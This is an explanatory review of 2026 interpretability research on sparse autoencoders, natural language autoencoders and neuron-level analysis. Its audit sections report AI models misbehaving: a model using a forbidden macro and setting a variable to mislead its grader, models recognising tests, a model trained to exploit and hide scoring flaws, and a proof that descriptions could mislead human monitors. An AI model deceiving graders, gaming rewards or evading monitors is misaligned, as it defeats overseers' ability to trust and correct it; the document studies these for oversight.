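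Dead latents, meaning those inactive on the last 1.5 million inputs, could distort this comparison. Their share grew with depth, which the researcher called the project's biggest technical problem. Suppose 80 of 100 latents score 0.8 and the other 20 score 0.6, for an average of 0.76. If the 20 die, the average rises to 0.80 although no latent has become easier to describe. The researcher therefore claimed only that the deep latents were about as interpretable as the shallow ones. Even similar scores are weak evidence that the latents match the model's features, since SAEs trained on random transformers also produce latents that score well.

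Another drawback, raised by a commenter, is that nonlinear layers around the code make it hard to trace how a latent arises from earlier parts of the language model and affects later ones. The researcher agreed, but thought this might be acceptable if the latents were more meaningful.

### Codes that only a deep decoder can use

A linear decoder does more than make such tracing possible. It also rules out many codes that a deep decoder would accept. Suppose a language model processes texts that are either French or German and deal with either law or sport, and that it represents each of these four properties by its own direction. A sensible code has one latent for each property. Here is a worse one, in which latents P and Q replace "law" and "sport":

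| Text | French | German | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, law | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French, sport | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| German, law | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| German, sport | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every text still activates exactly two latents, so a limit on active latents doesn't favour the sensible code. A decoder with one hidden layer recovers the law feature perfectly:

$$\text{law} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{French} + P - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{German} + Q - 1).$$

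Sport works the same way with P and Q exchanged. A linear decoder can't do this because each latent contributes a fixed amount of "law". The two legal texts together activate each of the four latents once, and so do the two sports texts, so the total contributions for each pair must be equal. But the totals would need to be 2 for the legal texts and 0 for the sports texts.

The effect of P also varies with the text. Removing it from the code removes law from the reconstruction of a French legal text, but sport from the reconstruction of a German sports text. With more hidden units, the decoder could undo almost any scrambling of the code.

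Descriptions would reveal P, because "French legal texts or German sports texts" is an odd thing to respond to. So the deep SAE's scores, unlike its reconstruction error, are some evidence that training did not scramble its code much.

### An autoencoder with English as its code

The most flexible decoder so far is a language model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector in English and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The encoder is the verbalizer and the decoder is the reconstructor. A training step works like this:

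1. The studied model processes a text. The researchers record its activation vector $h$ at one token, in one of the middle or later layers, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the studied model, receives a fixed prompt in which $h$ takes the place of one token. It writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that ends at the layer from which $h$ came, reads $z$ and outputs a vector $\hat{h}$.
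4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. It adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error, because gradients can't pass back through a choice of words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that this loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, they add a "warm start" before the main training and a penalty during it. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads many text snippets and writes down what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The penalty then discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style it learned in the warm start.

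The descriptions account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after the warm start, and 60 to 80% after the main training.

### How accurate the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and tested them on five tasks with known answers, such as classifying the text an activation came from. Accuracy improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On classification, the accuracy of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. They note that a language model that could read the text itself would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests compare NLAs with each other and don't show that NLAs are needed.

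Tests for hidden codes involved paraphrasing the verbalizer's descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their passages. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so evidently not much information was hidden in particular word choices or the order of the passages.

Many specific claims in the descriptions are false, however. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites accuracies for the Opus 4.6 NLA of 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about names and 24% for claims about details. For example, a description of a text about Korean royal history may name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and repeated claims.

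In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Another language model, given only a description, picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

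When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, both false claims and useful information increased as the reconstructions improved. The original study had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. The results may differ because the studies used different models and measures, but neither found the decline in false claims that one would expect if accurate reconstruction required true statements.

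They also point out that an informative description may not lower the reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but the two remaining directions still average to zero, so the best single guess has the same expected error as before. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the description to help recover the activation from a noisy copy, so ruling out directions does lower the error. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims.

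### Use in audits

Anthropic uses NLAs to investigate its models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. A version of Claude Mythos Preview used a macro against instructions and set a variable stating that it hadn't. The NLA described the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

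The most widely reported use is checking whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that descriptions referred to an evaluation on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in 16% of the runs of a test for destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. The model never mentioned any suspicion in the test for destructive actions. The figures depend on the procedure, which counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens had such a description, so they are better for comparing tests than for measuring what the model believes.

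In a more controlled test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Researchers had trained this model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, the agent found the cause in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools, including an SAE.

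It is unclear whether the NLA decoded the hidden motive from the activations or whether the activations triggered knowledge it already had. Its own training data did not mention the supposed flaws, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, which had learned about them. An auditor can find the motive either way, but if the knowledge was already in the verbalizer, the description can't be treated as a reading of one activation vector alone.

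Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this among the method's limits. The verbalizer is a complete language model and could draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. An NLA also reads only one layer. In the test with Haiku, NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring system. The method also takes a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

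### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction test checks whether a description identifies an activation, when it should check whether the description explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be all the reconstructor needs. Replacing the remark about bad news with a false explanation would barely change the score, as long as the reconstructor still produced a nearby vector.

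*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of this claim. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "rewarded" and "penalised" in its text, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading it. Every reconstruction stays the same, but a person now reads the opposite of what was meant. The 1989 argument about linear autoencoders has the same form, with an invertible matrix instead of a change of vocabulary.

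So a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a description's meaning is accurate. Denamganaï tested whether descriptions are misleading in practice, using NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from several candidates. The judge's score was the share of the possible improvement over uninformative evidence, so 0% means the evidence didn't help and 100% means a perfect ranking.

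When the false accounts described other conversations, judges given the NLA's description or the activation scored 58 to 74% on Qwen. When the false accounts described the same conversation with one or two facts changed, a language model reading the description scored 12% on Qwen and about 25% on Gemma. The same model scored 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

This supports Šekrst and Geld and goes further in one respect. The changed facts concerned the conversation, not the model's reasoning, so even the part of a description that identifies the right conversation is unreliable about its details.

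Another of Denamganaï's tests examined whether the descriptions explain why a model gave its answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information. Two other methods of turning activations into text did no better.

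Editing the descriptions produced opposing evidence. At the end of the first line of a couplet, the NLA for Opus 4.6 described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then rhymed with the new word. In another experiment, the prompt asked the model for an odd number but revealed that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description increased the share of odd answers more than a random change to the activations did.

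In the second case, the model was not about to write the edited word, so the effect can't come simply from making that word more likely. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but interpret it more cautiously. In their view, it shows that the state influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. They make a similar point about tests, where the state might represent how artificial a prompt looks.

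They also propose making such edits a routine check. If changing a claim doesn't affect the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does, one can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the claim implies. This is a sensible standard, and the reward experiment largely meets it. But most sentences in an audit have not been checked this way, and for a hidden motive it may not be obvious what behaviour to look for.

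Despite this criticism, the descriptions do contain some useful information about the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it did better from natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations evidently contained information that the model didn't use when asked. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, got more from the text alone. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They had an NLA describe the difference between each model's activations and those of its original version, and for most of the models this revealed the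 word.

### Where the readability comes from

The latents of an SAE start as random directions, so when one responds to Arabic script, training must have produced that response. An NLA starts with two models already trained on English text and on summaries written by a third model. Its readability therefore comes largely from this earlier training, and experiments have begun to show how much the later training adds.

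Training for reconstruction alone evidently doesn't keep the code readable. Without the warm start, the text in some of Anthropic's early runs became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

Zhang and Turner tested the influence of the summaries more directly by asking Claude to write false ones. They used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, and had another model judge whether the claims in the descriptions were true of the text.

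| Summaries for the warm start | Variance explained, at first | Variance explained, at the end | True claims, at first | True claims, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 33% | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs end with almost the same reconstruction quality, although the share of true claims differs about tenfold. Training on reconstruction did not correct the false start, and it made the ordinary NLA's claims less accurate. These NLAs are small and learned from a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is far more accurate but reconstructs less of the variance (61%), which also suggests that accuracy and reconstruction quality are separate.

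The false descriptions worked so well partly because they weren't entirely false. Even when told to invent everything, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. The passage about that word seems to account for most of their success, since an NLA that started from this passage alone explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also have varied with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor could learn, as in the example with "rewarded" and "penalised".

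The main training removes some of what the warm start puts in. When Zhang and Turner ended every summary with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbalizer copied it at first but dropped it within 100 training steps. Descriptions have limited space, and a sentence that never changes doesn't help to distinguish one activation from another. Training can leave in a false claim that varies with the text, because it does help.

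Training also adds information. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every measure improved sharply during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions and some measures kept improving, while other measures, including the ability to reveal a book's period, levelled off or declined. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces facts that matter to an auditor with facts that matter more for reconstruction.

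One remedy is to reward truth separately. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the descriptions against the text, then rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This made the descriptions vague when applied throughout training, but considerably more accurate, with little loss elsewhere, when applied only for the last 50 steps. However, the checker can only verify claims about the text, and there is no comparable way to check claims about what the model being studied is doing with it.

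*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets out another safeguard, which is to compare a verbalizer's own reconstructor with one that did not train alongside it. If the verbalizer and its reconstructor had developed a private vocabulary, the independent reconstructor should do worse on the same descriptions. Denamganaï made this comparison and found no sign of a private vocabulary in the NLA for Qwen, but some sign of one in the NLA for Gemma. Descriptions from both NLAs failed to separate true accounts from false ones, so a private vocabulary did not explain the failure.

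## The return to a network's own neurons, 2026

SAEs and NLAs both interpret a model through a second network, which adds uncertainty. An SAE trained from a different seed learns different latents, and an NLA's verbalizer can write things that the activation does not contain. In 2026, several groups asked whether the second network is necessary. If the units that a model forms in ordinary training are already interpretable, researchers could read them directly.

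These studies examine language models and image classifiers, not autoencoders, so their results don't show whether an autoencoder's code comes to contain concepts. They matter for the newer line of work because in 2023 Bricken and colleagues justified training SAEs by arguing that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

### How a neuron works in a current language model

In many current models, an MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$, multiplies them, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector $w$ back to the stream:

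$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution} = a\,w .$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and the first factor acts as a gate. If $g \cdot x = 3$ and $u \cdot x = 2$, the activation $a$ is about 5.7, and changing $u \cdot x$ to $-2$ makes it about $-5.7$. If $g \cdot x = -3$, the gate is almost closed, and with $u \cdot x = 2$ the activation is only about $-0.3$.

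The neuron can be strongly active with either sign, and different inputs can produce each sign. Each sign taken separately is called a pole. A pole is fairer to compare with an SAE latent than the whole neuron is, since a latent normally can't be negative.

### Circuits of about two hundred neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons responsible for particular behaviours of Llama 3.1 8B. One behaviour was subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

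They measured the difference $m$ between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. To estimate a neuron's influence on $m$, they compared a sentence with its counterpart, such as "The parent", and multiplied the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient of $m$. They then kept the most influential neurons, fixed all the others at their average activations, and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})} .$$

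If $m$ is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every neuron held at its average, and 3.8 with only the circuit working, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, holding the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaving the rest alone. If the circuit is complete, $m$ should then fall almost to 0.

A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, and circuits of SAE latents were no smaller. Earlier comparisons used a noisier method of estimating influence and treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's *output* as its neurons, which is why they favoured SAEs. The layer's output is the sum of all the contributions $a\,w$, and circuits built from its coordinates were about 100 times larger.

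This second difference is relevant to the old question of whether single units are special. After the 2013 test with random directions, the answer had seemed to be no. No nonlinear function acts on the coordinates of the layer's output one at a time, and Arora and colleagues think this is why the neurons work so much better. But the neurons and the output coordinates differ by more than a rotation, because a layer of this model has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. The SAEs also came from one public collection, so a better SAE might still give smaller circuits.

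A second experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the procedure selected 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Across the 50 questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

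The interventions are convincing for the neurons they cover, but these are a small, hand-picked share (23 of 257). The researchers also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cats, cars and dogs

Much of the case against neurons came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The network also seemed to spread a car feature over a set of dog neurons, which looked like superposition. Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find and publish these examples. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread both.

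The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes the new readings, in which the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and fireboat jets also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The "dog neurons" detect objects that face the camera and have two symmetrical sides, as dogs and cars do in many photographs.

On this account, the mistake came from a standard tool that searches numerically for the image that activates a neuron most. Le and colleagues had used this kind of search on their face unit. The training images contain many cats and dogs, so the search tends to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron needs them to activate. Cammarata's team constrained the search to activate the neuron more as real images do, and also looked at what suppresses it.

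Cammarata also argues that if the network had stored the car feature among the dog neurons, later neurons would have to read that particular combination to recover it. He found none that do, and he knows of no other published circuit with the required form. This argument is stronger than the new descriptions because it concerns how the network uses the neurons, while a description like "V shape" could fit by chance.

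### Retraining the image models

InceptionV1's last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of its last-layer neurons are now easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, one neuron might respond to all cars, while a large one has neurons for many kinds of car.

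These networks learned from labels, so the result is less surprising than it would be for an autoencoder. Their last layer feeds directly into categories that people chose, and neurons for kinds of car help tell cars apart. But the result challenges the view that storing many features inevitably makes neurons unreadable, since the space available for features did not change.

In a harsher test, Cammarata reduced one of InceptionV1's earlier layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Information could not bypass this layer, so if networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, they should do it here. Instead, all ten neurons were interpretable but broader. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

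The test is less decisive than it looks, because detectors for neighbouring angles could merge under either theory. They respond to many of the same curves, and the toy model of superposition also merges features that usually occur together when it runs short of dimensions. Features that rarely occur together would make a better test.

### One main job per pole

Cammarata's estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B drew the most attention. In preliminary audits, he judged that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

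The estimate is for individual poles, not whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and in some of those the two jobs would be unrelated. This matters little to a researcher who always checks the sign, but one job per pole isn't the same as one concept per neuron.

A neuron with "one main job" can also have secondary jobs that grew out of it. In the usual pattern, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization, a neuron extends its range in small steps during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

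A danger of this idea is that a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts. 高 gives the example of a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to dogs in flower fields and to broccoli. If every such chain counted as one job, no mixture could count as arbitrary. Researchers can test the idea on models whose training was recorded, where the intermediate steps should appear in the right order. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern has held wherever he looked.

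### Testing the descriptions

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), puts some of these claims in a more measurable form. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In addition to these, a shared expert is always on.

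They first set the weakest 92.2% of each token's neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many roles each neuron has. They traced strong activations back to the earlier neurons that caused them and forward to the later neurons that used them, then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

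Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines to test whether having few modes is particular to neurons. A direction that combines two neurons that respond to different things should have the modes of both. If random directions had as few modes as neurons, the small number would more likely come from the grouping method than from the neurons themselves.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

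- *Prediction.* A language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* A language model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, in passages where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers removed the real activations and put the predicted ones in their place. This recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
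- *Writing new text.* With the descriptions, language models wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The prediction test is the weakest because random text seldom exposes a description that is too broad, such as one that doesn't distinguish "stop" from "don't stop". Latents from transformers with random weights also did well on tests of this kind.

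Simulation is more demanding because it weights each error by how much it harms the model's predictions, so describing an unimportant part of a neuron's behaviour doesn't improve the score. A transformer with random weights couldn't pass in the same way, since its predictions are already useless and removing a neuron can't damage them. The third test is valuable because it goes beyond the data the descriptions came from. However, it checks only what activates the neuron most, so the description could still leave out other things the neuron responds to.

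### Judging a neuron by what it adds

All these descriptions mainly cover when a neuron is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. They did the work in Anthropic's Fellows programme.

Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the New Testament, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description based on when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

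This works because the vector $w$ is the same every time. Suppose the neuron's activation is $-4$ on the first prompt and $-3$ on the second. It then adds $-4w$ and $-3w$, which point in the same direction and differ only in length. (In this neuron, only negative activations occur with the gate open, so $-w$ is the direction that stands for "John".)

Shone and Dunlap translated such vectors into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the tool measures how later activity responds to small changes at a given layer, then averages the measurements over many tokens. The average gives one linear map per layer, and the map shows which words a direction makes more likely. They warn that some tokens contribute very noisy measurements that corrupt the average, so a translation can be wrong.

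By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron whose vector favours both "John" and "copper" would not count if only one of the two made a difference in each context. The measure also can't detect a neuron that is active in unrelated contexts if it adds the same thing in each. The 1% and Cammarata's 90% therefore measure different things, and neither confirms the other.

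The better measure depends on the purpose. One needs the inputs to learn what a model has detected in a text, and the outputs to learn why it gave an answer. Arora and colleagues used both, as did Tigges and colleagues in their analysis of modes.

Shone and Dunlap also addressed two objections to neurons. One is that each layer might represent concepts in its own way. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The other is that models spread facts over many neurons. They found that this was true, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

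### Larger models need more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The test measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the results for families of dense models, which have no router and use every neuron on every token.

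| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs about 20 times as many on each token.

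The increase is consistent with the claim that most neurons are readable. If neurons become more specialised in larger models, as in Cammarata's image classifiers, a model may well need more of them for the same token. But a full explanation of a single prediction then gets longer as models grow, and 286,000 descriptions are too many for anyone to read. The circuits of 200 neurons are much smaller because they explain only a preference between two forms of a verb, and because the other neurons are held at their average values instead of being set to zero.

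inneratom-ai also recalculated the original figure. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and had left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. When all the neurons compete in one ranking, 12% are enough. The model is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

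Another objection is that an expert's neurons may look very selective partly because they are tested only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. This may not apply to the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested that model.

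### Which text, and what counts as one thing

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that everything depends on the texts used in the tests. One motive for interpretability research is to anticipate what a model will do in situations nobody has tried, so success on ordinary text is not enough. The post suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, system prompts, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

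The objection is strongest for the weak activations. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2, and removing these activations raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000. The average then rises by 0.0005, or 0.025%, which would be too small to notice beside the 2.9%. If the model does something harmful on exactly those tokens, the experiment will have removed the evidence without anyone noticing. The passages that language models wrote to activate neurons go somewhat beyond ordinary text, but they start from descriptions the researchers already had.

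Even on a fixed set of texts, the share of interpretable neurons depends on what counts as one concept. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages change with the cut-off for weak activations, and with choices such as whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one concept. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people related to him. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". He doesn't consider a single score very important, but early reviewers of a draft without one wanted at least a rough number.

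Tigges and colleagues try to avoid the problem by grouping activations according to their causes and effects. This improves on asking a person whether two texts seem similar, but clustering also needs a rule for when two circuits are different enough to separate, and a stricter rule would produce more modes. Mode counts are most informative when researchers apply the same rule to different models, or to neurons and random directions. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.

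### The residual stream

Even if most neurons are readable, some uses of a second network would still be necessary. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs compression more, as in Llama 3.1 8B, where about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Another is that superposition everywhere in the model would cause too much interference.

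This would reconcile the toy model of superposition with the neuron studies, because the toy model's code, like the residual stream, has no nonlinear function acting on each unit. Success with neurons doesn't show how to divide up a vector from that stream, though the fixed vectors $w$ that the neurons add to it are an obvious place to start.

### Anthropic's change of aim

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable parts and describe how those parts work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. Smith and seven colleagues had announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind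 a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has spent much of its time investigating such cases. This changes what a method has to do, because an investigator looking for the cause of one incident doesn't need a complete list of features. It doesn't imply that a full decomposition is impossible, or that neurons or latents are the wrong parts.

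In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on tasks of this kind. Neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by fine-tuning.
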